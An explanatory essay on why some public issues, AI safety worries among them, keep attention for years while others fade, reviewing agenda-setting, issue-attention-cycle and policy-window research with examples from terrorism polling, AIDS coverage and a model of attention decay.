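# Why some AI safety issues hold public attention for years while others fade

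## What it means for an issue to hold attention

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. It covers many separate worries, and the public has not treated them alike. Some come back year after year. Others fill the news around one election or one scandal and then largely drop out of it. Communication researchers and political scientists have studied this unevenness for more than half a century, mostly on subjects such as disease, crime and war. Seven AI issues give a sense of the range:

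- Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.
- Job loss is the prospect that AI takes over paid work and leaves people unemployed or on lower wages.
- Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, together with the chips and buildings that supply it.
- Model evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, before or after release.
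- Election deepfakes are realistic fake recordings or images of candidates and officials, which someone makes with AI to mislead voters.
- Algorithmic bias occurs when automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others, for instance in hiring, lending or policing.
- Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each strike.

### Attention, salience, concern and action

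When people say an issue is "getting attention", they may mean attention in the strict sense, salience, concern or policy action. Attention in the strict sense is the share of news, talk, searches or official time that an issue takes up in a given period. Salience is how important the issue is to people relative to other issues, and the best sign of it is that they name the issue without prompting. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about it directly in a survey. Policy action is the laws governments pass, the rules they enforce and the money they spend. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019), however, found the concept of salience underspecified and at times contradictory across the political science literature.

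Dearing and Rogers (1996), in *Agenda-Setting*, define an agenda as a set of issues "communicated in a hierarchy of importance at a point in time". The media agenda is the press's ranking, the public agenda is the public's, and the policy agenda is the one officials work from. Dearing and Rogers use "issue" only for a social problem that the mass media have covered. By their account, smoking before 1970 was a major problem, with millions dying of cancer, but not an important public issue.

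The study that gave the field its name compared two of these rankings. In autumn 1968, as Dearing and Rogers recount, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on. They then counted stories in the nine news outlets that served the town. The five issues voters named most often ranked in almost the same order in the coverage. Because McCombs and Shaw compared the rankings at only one moment, their study cannot show which changed first. They also did not measure what officials did.

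An invented case shows how much the measures can differ. In March a home battery catches fire in an apartment block and four people die. Battery safety takes up 6% of that month's front-page stories, up from almost nothing. In the monthly poll, 1% of people name it as the country's top problem, while 48% say they are worried about it when asked. The legislature holds no hearing and no member files a bill. By September the stories have stopped and nobody names the issue, though 45% still say they are worried. That month the standards agency issues a binding rule on battery casings, which only the trade press reports. Someone would therefore date the issue to March from newspaper coverage but to September from the regulations.

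### What each instrument records and misses

Counts of news stories are the most common measure of the media agenda. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, counted all 6,694 stories about AIDS in three American newspapers and on three television networks from June 1981 to December 1988. Coverage largely rose and fell together across the outlets, which suggests that a few of them can stand in for the national press. But a count only measures what editors chose to run, so it leaves out who read the stories and what they made of them. It can also be a poor guide to the size of the problem. For six months in 1981 and 1982, neither The New York Times nor the Los Angeles Times printed anything about AIDS, although the epidemic was concentrated in their cities.

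Search and page-view data come closer to measuring what people look for. Google publishes search interest as an index from 0 to 100, scaled to the peak in the chosen period and place, so a reading of 50 doesn't show how many people searched. Wikipedia publishes actual counts of page views. Neither source shows why people looked, so a student writing an essay counts the same as a frightened parent.

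Researchers mostly measure salience with an open-ended question that the polling company Gallup has asked since the 1930s, about the most important problem facing the country. Respondents see no list, so they can name only issues that come to mind. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the answers combine how important an issue is with how badly it is going. In his model, a person names the issue with the highest value of b × |S − Q|, where b is the weight the person gives the issue, S is the policy or condition the person wants, and Q is the one the person sees.

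Suppose a voter gives terrorism and the economy a weight of 0.3 each, and sees a gap of 2 on terrorism and 1 on the economy. Multiplying weight by gap gives terrorism a score of 0.6 and the economy 0.3, so she names terrorism. If a recession then widens the economic gap to 3, the economy scores 0.9 and she names it instead, though her view of terrorism has not changed. People can also stop naming an issue because they think the government is handling it well. In early 2014 Gallup found that Americans rated terrorism well above average in importance but were less dissatisfied with its handling than with that of almost any other issue. Rewording the question does little to separate how important people think an issue is from how much of a problem they think it is. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared answers about the most important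 "issue" with answers about the most important "problem" and found them very similar.

Poll results also depend on how open-ended answers are sorted into categories. In November 2001, Gallup (2001) reported that 37% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem, with another 13% listed under fear or fear of war and 9% under national security. Broader categories would have produced a much larger figure for terrorism from the same interviews. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for September 2026 has no row for AI, and the nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1%.

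When a poll lists issues, respondents don't have to recall them, and when it has them rate each issue, they don't have to choose among them. In August 2010, when 1% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, 75% rated it extremely or very important to their vote, according to Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010). They rated the economy, jobs and several other issues higher. Even when respondents must choose one answer, the result depends on the options offered. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in late August 2026 asked for the biggest threat to the safety of average Americans, and 33% picked domestic terrorism and 20% foreign terrorism, according to The Standard's *25 years after 9/11, Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026). So more than half chose some form of terrorism, in a month when hardly anyone named it unprompted as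 the country's top problem.

Worry scales measure concern about one issue at a time, and people can worry about many issues at once. The scales are also sensitive to wording. Since 1995, Gallup (2026) has asked Americans how worried they are that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism, but the wording has changed. The earliest versions specified an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing, and those from September and October 2001 said "a terrorist attack" where later ones say "terrorism".

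Another weakness of all survey series is that somebody has to pay for the question. Rogers and colleagues found six national polls on AIDS in 1983, none in 1984 and 13 in 1985, and media organisations had commissioned 62% of the polls in the study's collection. A series may therefore lack data for the years when the press had lost interest, which are the years that matter most for judging whether concern lasted.

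Bills and hearings are the usual measures of the policy agenda. Hearings take up scarce committee time, so they are decent evidence that legislators are attending to an issue. Bills are easy to introduce and most fail, so the number of bills is a weak sign of action. Neither measure captures the work done without a vote by agencies and courts or under existing laws. Rogers and colleagues instead used federal spending on AIDS research and education, which is closer to action but is reported only once a year.

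### Share and volume

An issue can receive more stories even as its share of AI coverage shrinks. In a hypothetical national press that prints 100,000 stories a year, 500 stories concern AI in the first year, and 100 of those concern algorithmic bias. Three years later, 6,000 stories concern AI, and 300 of those concern bias. Bias coverage has tripled, rising from 0.1% to 0.3% of all news, but it has fallen from 20% to 5% of AI news. Any claim that an AI issue has "faded" is therefore incomplete without the total it is measured against.

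The same arithmetic applies to surveys that accept several answers from each person. Gallup's percentages for September 2026 add up to 133%. The government and poor leadership came up in the answers of 30% of respondents, but made up only about 23% of all the answers. Wlezien notes that if mentions of one problem stay constant while total mentions rise, its share must fall.

Share of attention is still the better measure of competition between issues. Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* treats attention as a zero-sum game because people can attend to only so many issues at once. His own test on three issues only partly fit this view, since some issues competed with each other while in other cases one drew attention towards another. Related issues, such as different worries about AI, may also draw attention towards each other.

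### Three shapes and a test of durability

Attention to an issue tends to follow one of three patterns. It may spike once and fall back close to where it began, as we would expect from the issue-attention cycle, Anthony Downs's account of public interest. It may settle at a level well above the old one. Or it may fall away and surge again repeatedly, usually when something new happens.

AIDS coverage shows why nobody can tell a spike from a plateau early on. In May 1983 a medical journal's press release suggested that "routine household contact" might spread the disease. The six outlets ran 201 stories in four months, compared with 59 in the previous 23 months, and then coverage subsided. At the end of 1984 this would have looked much like a spike. In July 1985 the film star Rock Hudson disclosed that he had AIDS, and a month later a dispute began over whether Ryan White, a 13-year-old with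 the disease, could attend his Indiana school. Average coverage rose from about 14 stories a month to 143 and stayed high through 1988. Only 191 stories were about the two events themselves. Rogers and colleagues attribute the plateau to a succession of sub-issues, including children with AIDS, compulsory testing and privacy, each of which gave editors a new angle on the disease.

Durability is how long an issue stays above a stated level of attention, or how reliably it returns there. A workable test uses a measure, threshold and period chosen before anyone looks at the result. A reasonable threshold is one quarter of the first peak, over at least three years from that peak. An issue that stays above the threshold throughout has plateaued. One that drops below it and recovers at least twice, after separate events, is durable by return. Any other issue has faded on that measure, though it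 may not have faded on others. The quarter and the three years are conventions, and a result that changes when either is adjusted slightly is weak. The simpler test for policy is whether the law, agency or budget line is still operating at the end of the period.

### What outlasted the fear of terrorism

Polls of Americans about terrorism since the attacks of September 11, 2001 are among the longest records of an issue losing salience. Just before the attacks, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem. A month later, 46% did. By August 2026 the share was under 1%, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026), which uses Gallup's figures. Answers to Gallup's question about worry followed a very different course.

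| Date | Named terrorism as top problem | Very or somewhat worried about becoming a victim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 46% | 51% |
| November 2001 | 37% | 39% |
| September 2002 | 19% | 38% |
| August–September 2006 | 11% | 45% |
| January 2010 | 8% | 42% |
| December 2015 | 16% | 51% |
| August 2026 | under 1% | 37% |

Concern about terrorism in August 2026 was within the margin of error of its November 2001 level, but the share of Americans who called it the top problem had fallen from more than a third to almost none. By the test above, with the threshold at 11.5%, salience lasted roughly five years. It crossed the threshold again in December 2015, when mentions jumped from 3% to 16% in a month (The Washington Times, 2015). Smaller surges, such as the one after a failed airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009, did not reach it. Gallup's *Fewer Americans Say Terrorism Top Problem* links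 such surges mostly to new threats or potential attacks.

The institutions created after the September 11 attacks have held up better than public concern about terrorism. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in 2001, the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004. Each brought staff and a yearly budget that do not depend on people naming terrorism as a concern in polls. An agency can also move on to another issue. By 2026, for example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of Homeland Security, was carrying out an immigration crackdown in Minnesota. Passengers still go through the airport checks introduced after the attacks, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll found majorities in favour of them.

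Laws are less secure when they carry an expiry date. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Congress renewed it through years in which few people named terrorism as a top concern, then let it lapse on June 12, 2026. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that the parties were close to an extension until President Trump lost the Democrats' support by picking an acting intelligence director with no demonstrated national security experience. An older dispute over whether agents should need a warrant to search Americans' messages also contributed. Public indifference does not seem to have caused the lapse.

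The surveillance continued even after the statute lapsed. A court approves the collection for a year at a time, and that approval stays in force if the statute lapses, with fines of $250,000 a day for companies that refuse to comply (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). By November, two senior Democrats were pressing for renewal before the new Congress arrived (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On November 18, it was still unsettled whether the annual defense bill would include the renewal (anoni.net community, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026), and the agencies were still collecting under the court's March approval.

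## Why public issues rise and fall

Americans stopped naming terrorism as a top problem, but the airport checks and surveillance continued. A theory of public attention needs to explain both. Social scientists proposed several such theories between 1972 and 1997. All of them treat attention as scarce, but they differ on what draws it away from an issue and how much remains afterwards.

### The issue-attention cycle

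The best-known account began as an essay about the environment, which had only recently become a popular cause. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, wanted to know how long the American public would go on caring about it. Public attention, he wrote, "rarely remains sharply focused upon any one domestic issue for very long", even when the problem is serious and unsolved. He described a cycle of five stages:

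1. In the pre-problem stage the harm already exists, but only its victims and some experts or interest groups pay attention to it. Conditions are often worse at this point than when the public finally takes notice.
2. Next comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic event wakes people up, and they feel both frightened and confident that the country can solve the problem if it tries.
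3. People then realise what a solution would cost. It would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice by large groups, because the harm often comes from arrangements that benefit many people. Cars cause smog, for example, but drivers want to keep driving.
4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some feel threatened by the changes and avoid thinking about them, and others get bored. By this time a newer issue has usually reached its second stage.
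5. In the post-problem stage the issue receives little attention apart from occasional revivals. Any agencies and programmes that the government set up during the enthusiasm may still be running.

Downs gave no length for any stage, so his theory predicts the order of events but not their dates. He also thought that problems that have been through the cycle "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than before it (quoted in Simonpoli 2023, a student guide to the theory).

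Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it had three traits. First, a minority suffers from it much more than most people do, so most people have no daily reminder of it. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering bring real benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is, and much of the public consumes news as entertainment. The battery fires in the earlier invented case have all three traits, because few people live in the building that burned, millions like cheap batteries, and there is nothing new to film after March.

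Simonpoli applies the traits to racism in the United States after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Protest was intense for some months and then subsided, but the disparity in fatal police shootings persisted. In data for 2015 to 2022, police fatally shot black people at a rate of 6 per million and white people at a rate of 2.4 per million. Most white Americans did not experience the problem themselves, and some stood to lose from the remedies. Simonpoli adds that people could not blame racism on a small group of villains, the way they can blame climate change on the fossil fuel industry.

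Downs had made a similar point in 1972, when he predicted that concern for the environment would fade more slowly than concern about most other issues. Pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone. The public could blame a few companies for much of it, and new technology might reduce it without asking people to live very differently. "The environment" was also vague enough to cover many separate complaints, and the industry that sold clean-up equipment would have its own reasons to keep public attention on the subject. Someone can check for these conditions before an issue peaks, so they are more useful for prediction than the five stages.

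### Competition for limited room

In Downs's account, rival issues matter mainly at the fourth stage, when people are already tiring of the old one. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) put competition at the centre of their account. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in many "public arenas", such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, charities, films and research bodies. Each arena has a carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many columns and reporters, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. Members of the public also have limited time, money and sympathy for matters outside their own lives.

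These limits don't depend on how many serious problems the world has. A legislature that can hold 40 days of hearings a year holds 40 days' worth whether the country has 50 serious problems or 500. A problem can therefore lose its place to another one without getting any better. It can also lose its place to a different description of the same situation. Traffic deaths might reach the news as a story about drunk drivers or as one about unsafe cars, with different culprits and remedies in each.

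Editors and politicians favour problems that are dramatic, fit familiar cultural themes and are framed in ways powerful groups can accept. They also look for novelty. When an arena carries the same warning too often in the same words, it becomes saturated and the audience stops responding, so advocates have to find new material. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, which draws on the theory, describes advocates tying their claims to current events in new ways while trying not to bombard the public with redundant messages. Advocates should find new material more easily for easy issues, which people can judge by their gut response to the ends, than for hard issues, which require technical knowledge of the means.

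An issue can survive periods without wide public attention. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarise the theory as a three-level hierarchy of problems. A few problems are celebrities. A larger group gets some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain it. Most problems get little attention. The people working on these middle-level problems watch several arenas at once, so a court case can prompt a newspaper series, which can prompt a hearing, which gives the newspaper another story. An issue with such a network can drop off the front page and still have a reporter covering it, a conference discussing it and a subcommittee working on it. When an event makes the issue newsworthy again, these people have figures and proposals ready.

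Hilgartner and Bosk predict that public attention to an issue will surge repeatedly, whereas Downs predicts one large surge and some small ones. AIDS coverage fits Hilgartner and Bosk's prediction well because it moved through a succession of sub-issues.

### From the press to the public

Neither theory explains much about how issues in the news become issues that people consider important. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) was the first well-known attempt to measure this. McCombs and Shaw studied undecided voters in Chapel Hill during the 1968 presidential campaign because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign news. The voters' priorities matched those of their news outlets.

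McCombs and Shaw sorted the 100 voters' answers into five main issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. They counted how much coverage each issue received, separating prominent stories, such as front-page leads, from minor ones. The correlation between voters' emphasis on the issues and the emphasis in news coverage was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are strikingly high, but with only five issues, a small change in one could have moved the result a good deal.

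They also tested a rival explanation, that voters notice only what their favoured candidate talks about. If so, the priorities of people who leaned towards a candidate should have matched the news about that candidate better than the news as a whole. In most comparisons, they matched the news as a whole better. This supports the idea that general news coverage influences voters' priorities, although data from a single point in time can't show which influenced the other.

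If the press does set the public's priorities, an issue should stay salient for about as long as editors cover it and become less salient soon after they stop. The theory is only about salience, so it does not predict that concern will fall at the same rate, and in the terrorism polls the two did not fall at the same rate.

Zhu's 1992 study combined agenda-setting with competition between issues by treating public attention as a zero-sum game. In the simplest version, the public has 100 points of attention, and 40 of them go to the budget deficit. If a war then takes 30 points, drawn proportionally from every other issue, the deficit falls to 28, even though the government owes as much as before and newspapers may be printing as many stories about it. Zhu tested the idea on the federal deficit, the recession and the Gulf War, using American polls and news coverage from around 1990. The three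 issues only partly competed for attention, so the total amount of attention is better measured than assumed to be fixed.

*Situation or Social Problem*, a content analysis of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, gives another reason to doubt that competition between social problems is zero-sum. Some articles presented homelessness as a social problem that called for a response, while others mentioned it as a circumstance in another story. If some news space goes to things other than social problems, one problem can gain coverage at the expense of sport or celebrity news without taking any from other problems. Zero-sum competition is more likely on a front page or in a poll that allows one answer than across everything people read and talk about.

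### From attention to policy

An issue can be widely discussed for months and leave no law behind. John Kingdon, a political scientist, studied why some subjects reach the point of decision in Washington while others wait. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he drew on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. He described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

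- The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to see as problems, through statistics, crises or complaints about existing programmes.
- The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists draft, criticise and revise these for years, and the ones that survive are those that look workable, affordable and acceptable.
- The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and campaigns by organised groups.

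A "policy window" opens when a change in the problem or politics stream gives advocates a chance to join all three streams. *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, calls the issue "ripe" at that point. Someone still has to join the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Supporters of public transport, for instance, promoted much the same proposal first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to air pollution and later to the energy shortage.

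Policy windows close quickly. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail to get a decision and stop spending time on it. The event that opened the window passes from the news, or the people who cared about it leave office. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal ready. Kingdon therefore gives little weight to how long a burst of public attention lasts. A month of attention may achieve more when specialists have already spent ten years on a bill than a year would before they have started.

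Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines events that open policy windows, including earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible in future, and affects a particular place or group of people. The public and officials must also learn of it at virtually the same time, which means no official or company has a head start in deciding how the public will hear of it. This definition excludes AI harms that are gradual or that come to light in a technical report months later.

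The Exxon Valdez oil spill was Birkland's clearest case of an event that changed policy. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for about 14 years before the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The bills already existed, and the spill made continuing to block them politically risky.

A disaster does much less to raise an issue when no organised group uses it to press for change. After each earthquake, a community of seismologists and engineers testified and pressed for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes also caused great damage, but there was no comparable group for them, and talk in Congress after a hurricane tended to concern relief for the victims. *Situation or Social Problem* similarly found that newspapers were much more likely to describe homelessness as a social problem after events that activists or officials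 had promoted to them than after events that nobody had promoted. An accident may get an issue into the news, but the people who explain the accident have a large influence on whether it comes to be seen as part of a wider problem.

### What a burst of attention leaves behind

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a surge of attention matters mainly for what the government builds during it. Their *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes policy as stable for long periods, with short bursts of rapid change. In the stable periods, a small group of officials, legislators and industry representatives controls a subject with little interference. Their control depends on a favourable public image of the policy and on keeping decisions in a friendly venue, such as a particular committee. If the image changes, or opponents find another venue, outsiders come in and policy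 can change quickly.

They distinguish two kinds of burst. In a wave of enthusiasm, people are excited about what the government could achieve, as in Downs's second stage, and the government creates new agencies and puts specialists in charge of them. In a wave of criticism, people attack the arrangements made during an earlier wave. Civilian nuclear power in the United States went through both. After the Second World War, Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee to oversee it, and for two decades most coverage of nuclear power was favourable and specialists made most of the decisions. From the late 1960s, opponents drew attention to accidents and waste, and took their case to courts, state governments and other committees. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the joint committee in 1977.

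Public attention can fade while the institutions it created continue. An agency founded during a month of alarm acquires staff, a budget, clients and a legal duty to produce reports, and each of these gives somebody a reason to keep the subject alive. But an agency can also last while working against the concern that created it, for instance if the industry it regulates comes to dominate it. Its survival shows that an official body still has responsibility for the issue, but doesn't show progress on the problem.

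### A model of decay

Attention that turns into something permanent should fade more slowly than attention that consists only of talk. *The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (Candia et al., 2019) models a similar idea mathematically. The model separates communicative memory, which people sustain by talking to each other, from cultural memory, which consists of records such as texts and recordings. Communicative memory fades quickly, but some of it passes into records, which lose their audience more slowly.

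If u is the attention in talk and v the attention in records, the model consists of two equations:

du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

At the start all the attention is talk, so u = N and v = 0. Solving the equations and adding u and v gives the total:

S(t) = N[(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r·e^(−qt)] / (p + r − q)

The symbols have these meanings:

- S(t) is the total attention remaining at time t after the peak.
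- N is the attention at the peak, when t = 0.
- p is the rate at which talk dies out and leaves nothing behind.
- r is the rate at which talk passes into records.
- q is the rate at which records lose attention.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

At t = 0 both exponentials equal 1, so the bracket becomes p + r − q, the fraction cancels, and S(0) = N, as it should. The formula does not work if p + r equals q, but in practice talk fades much faster than records do.

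Suppose two issues peak at the same height, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.02 a month for both, but r = 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second. After 12 months, about 3% of the peak remains for the first issue and about 17% for the second. For the first issue, the terms in the bracket are 0.38 × e^(−4.92), or about 0.003, and 0.01 × e^(−0.24), or about 0.008. Their sum divided by 0.39 is about 0.027. For the second issue, the terms are about 0.001 and 0.079, and the divisor is 0.48.

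| Rate at which talk passes into records (r) | Left after 3 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a month | 31% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.1 a month | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.4 a month | 53% | 40% | 25% |

After three months, the first two issues would be hard to tell apart in noisy news data. After a year, the second has about six times as much attention left as the first. It still fails the earlier durability test, which requires an issue to keep a quarter of its peak attention for three years. With these values of p and q, an issue passes only if r is slightly above 0.4. At that value, as much talk turns into records as disappears. If the model described politics, a single burst of attention would keep very few issues prominent.

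It is unknown whether the curve describes politics. Candia and colleagues fitted it to citations of scientific papers and patents, and to online attention to songs, films and biographies, but not to political issues. The periods were also much longer. They estimated that music stays in communicative memory for about 5.6 years and biographies for 20 to 30. The comparison of an agency or a law to a cultural record is mine, not theirs. The curve also only goes down, so it cannot account for the jump in AIDS coverage after Rock Hudson's disclosure, or the return of terrorism as a top problem in December 2015.

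### Do issues really follow the cycle?

The main objection to Downs is that many issues do not follow the cycle he described. AIDS coverage leveled off instead of declining, and wars hold attention for as long as they last. Downs based the cycle on his impression of environmental politics, without any quantitative data, and was unclear about how widely it applied. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he wrote of "most key domestic problems" on one page and conceded a few pages later that not all major social problems go through the cycle.

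They tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. They sorted these by policy area and decade, reasoning that a government reorganises what it is paying attention to. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s.

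This supports Downs less than it seems, because one of any five decades is bound to be the busiest, and an even spread would put 20% of the activity in each. Environmental activity plainly surged in the 1970s, which had 67% of the total. Activity on natural resources was 26% in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and 29% in the 1970s, which looks more like an issue that faded and returned.

Peters and Hogwood also report that activity after a peak was on average 66% higher than before it, as Downs had predicted. But the periods they compare differ in length. Their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" twelve and a half. Counting events per year gives a more mixed result for the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s. Defence, international affairs and welfare had more events per year after their peaks than before, while housing fell from about 2.3 to 1.5 and transport from 2.2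 to 1.8.

Whether public opinion influences government action is also disputed. Peters and Hogwood compared peaks in organisational activity with peaks in public concern, measured by answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the decade after. But *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities*, an article from the political science site Good Authority that draws on 268 scholarly histories of American policy since 1945, reports that significant new laws, orders, rules and court decisions were no more likely when the public considered an issue the country's most important problem.

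The two findings can both be true. A decade is a coarse unit. An office can also open, merge or change its name without a significant change in policy. The histories cover changes that experts judged important, and these may depend more on bargaining among officials than on the public mood. Public attention seems more likely to make the government reorganise than change its policies.

Defenders of the cycle have two replies. The first is that Downs meant it only for problems with his three traits, so a war or an epidemic that frightens the majority is not a counterexample. Peters and Hogwood similarly separate crises such as the Second World War from the kind of issue Downs had in mind. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since anyone can decide afterwards that an issue that lasted must have lacked a trait. A proper test would classify issues before attention to them peaks.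 The second reply, which follows from Baumgartner and Jones, is that Downs was often right about the public losing interest but wrong to treat what happens afterwards as unimportant. On that view, we can infer little about policy from a decline in attention until we know what the government created in the meantime.

Each theory gives a different answer to what will make an issue last:

| Theory | What should make an issue last |
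|---|---|
| Downs | It affects most people directly, stays dramatic and has remedies that cost the majority little |
| Hilgartner and Bosk | A network of advocates keeps finding new and dramatic versions of it |
| McCombs and Shaw | The press keeps covering it prominently |
| Zhu | No larger issue arrives to take its share |
| Kingdon | Specialists have a workable proposal ready when a window opens |
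| Birkland | Sudden, visible harms recur, and an organised group makes use of them |
| Baumgartner and Jones | The government creates institutions during the burst of attention |
| Candia and colleagues | A large part of the talk passes into lasting records |

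## How simplicity and expertise affect how long an issue lasts

An issue's simplicity and the expertise behind it both matter in several of these theories. Advocates can more easily keep an issue dramatic if people grasp it quickly, and a proposal will be ready when a policy window opens only if specialists have been working on one. Researchers have mostly studied the two traits separately. Work on simplicity is largely about voters and the press, and work on expertise is largely about regulators and treaties.

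### What makes an issue simple

Roger Cobb and Charles Elder's *Participation in American Politics* (1972) asks why some disputes spread from the people directly involved to the wider public. Cobb and Elder thought five characteristics mattered:

- Specificity is how narrowly the parties define the issue. A vague issue should spread further, because more people can see their own grievance in it.
- Social significance is how many people the issue affects. The more it affects, the further it should spread.
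- Temporal relevance is whether the issue has long-term implications or concerns a passing circumstance. Long-term issues should spread further.
- Complexity is how much technical knowledge a person needs to follow the issue. Less technical issues should spread further.
- Categorical precedence is whether officials have handled similar cases before. An issue without a clear precedent should spread further, because officials can't dispose of it by routine.

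These are predictions about how many people an issue reaches, so they bear only indirectly on how long it lasts.

The distinction between easy and hard issues comes from research on voting. In *The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, Carmines and Stimson (1980) argued that whether people who vote on issues are better informed than other voters depends on the issue. Political scientists had tended to assume that they were. Carmines and Stimson proposed that people who vote on an easy issue are no more sophisticated than people who don't vote on issues at all, because a gut response is enough. Their example of an easy issue was racial desegregation, and their example of a hard one was how to withdraw from Vietnam.

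An easy issue, in their account, is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has been on the political agenda for a long time. The last criterion makes it hard to test whether easy issues last longer, because an issue must already have lasted to count as easy.

A long time on the agenda could plausibly be either a cause or a result of an issue being easy. Years of argument may teach people which side they are on, so that a technical question becomes a matter of loyalty. Or symbolic issues may last longer, and the old issues on the agenda are easy because the hard ones have dropped off. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to classify issues by the first two marks when they first appear and then follow them over time.

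American monetary policy went from a hard issue to an easy one in the 1890s. Cizmar (2011), in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, describes how a dispute over whether to coin silver as well as gold split the parties. Farmers in the South and West were in debt while crop prices fell. They knew they were struggling without studying monetary theory, and they could see that more money in circulation would raise prices. In 1896 William Jennings Bryan told the Democratic convention that the gold standard would crucify mankind "upon a cross of gold". The economics was still as difficult, but people could now judge the issue by a hardship and an image.

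Cizmar concludes that political discourse makes issues easy and that no issue is easy by nature. Carmines and Stimson partly concede this, writing that all issues have simple and complex facets and that which ones predominate is an empirical question. Cizmar tested the idea with survey experiments that gave people easy or hard arguments about import limits, the International Criminal Court, the gold standard and abortion. She found that framing has limits. Attitudes to abortion, for example, were already entrenched, which suggests that an issue can become so familiar that new arguments make little difference.

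She also raises a problem for the idea that hard issues struggle to hold attention. In American surveys about the country's most important problem, people focused on the economy and foreign policy, which political scientists usually call hard issues. Cizmar calls these "performance issues". Voters can't say which interest rate would be best, but they can tell whether they have work or whether a war is going badly. An issue may therefore hold attention as long as people can judge the results, even if almost nobody understands the remedy.

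### What people see for themselves

Communication researchers call an issue obtrusive when people experience it directly. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, proposed that the news influences opinion about an issue more when the issue is less obtrusive and has been prominent for less time. When he compared network television news with national polls, coverage appeared to influence concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about the cost of living, unemployment and crime, which people could observe for themselves.

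If Zucker is right, an obtrusive issue can hold public attention after editors lose interest, but an unobtrusive one depends on continued coverage. A study of pollution from 1970 to 1990 by the communication researcher Christine Ader fits this. The public's ranking of pollution as an issue followed press coverage rather than actual pollution levels. Pollution fell overall during that period while coverage rose. So an unobtrusive problem can hold public attention even as it improves, provided the press keeps covering it.

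Zucker's second condition, time, may help explain the third mark of an easy issue. The longer an issue has been in the news, the more people have made up their minds about it, and the less another month of coverage should change their opinions. Public opinion on old issues would then be more stable, even if the issues had become no simpler.

Obtrusiveness cannot be the whole explanation, because people don't respond equally to everything they learn from the news. In *The Media Agenda-Setting Effect of Concrete versus Abstract Issues* (1990), Aileen Yagade and David Dozier compared news coverage with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Concern tended to follow coverage of drug abuse and energy, which they classed as concrete, but not coverage of the nuclear arms race and the federal budget deficit, which they classed as abstract, meaning hard for people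 to picture. Few Americans had direct experience of the arms race, so on Zucker's account the press should have strongly influenced concern about it. With only four issues, the study can't rule out that something other than abstractness explains the results for the deficit and the arms race.

This result may still be compatible with Cobb and Elder's view that vagueness helps an issue spread, because an issue can have both a vague aim and a concrete harm. Downs noted how vague "the environment" was, for example, but a seabird covered in oil is easy to picture.

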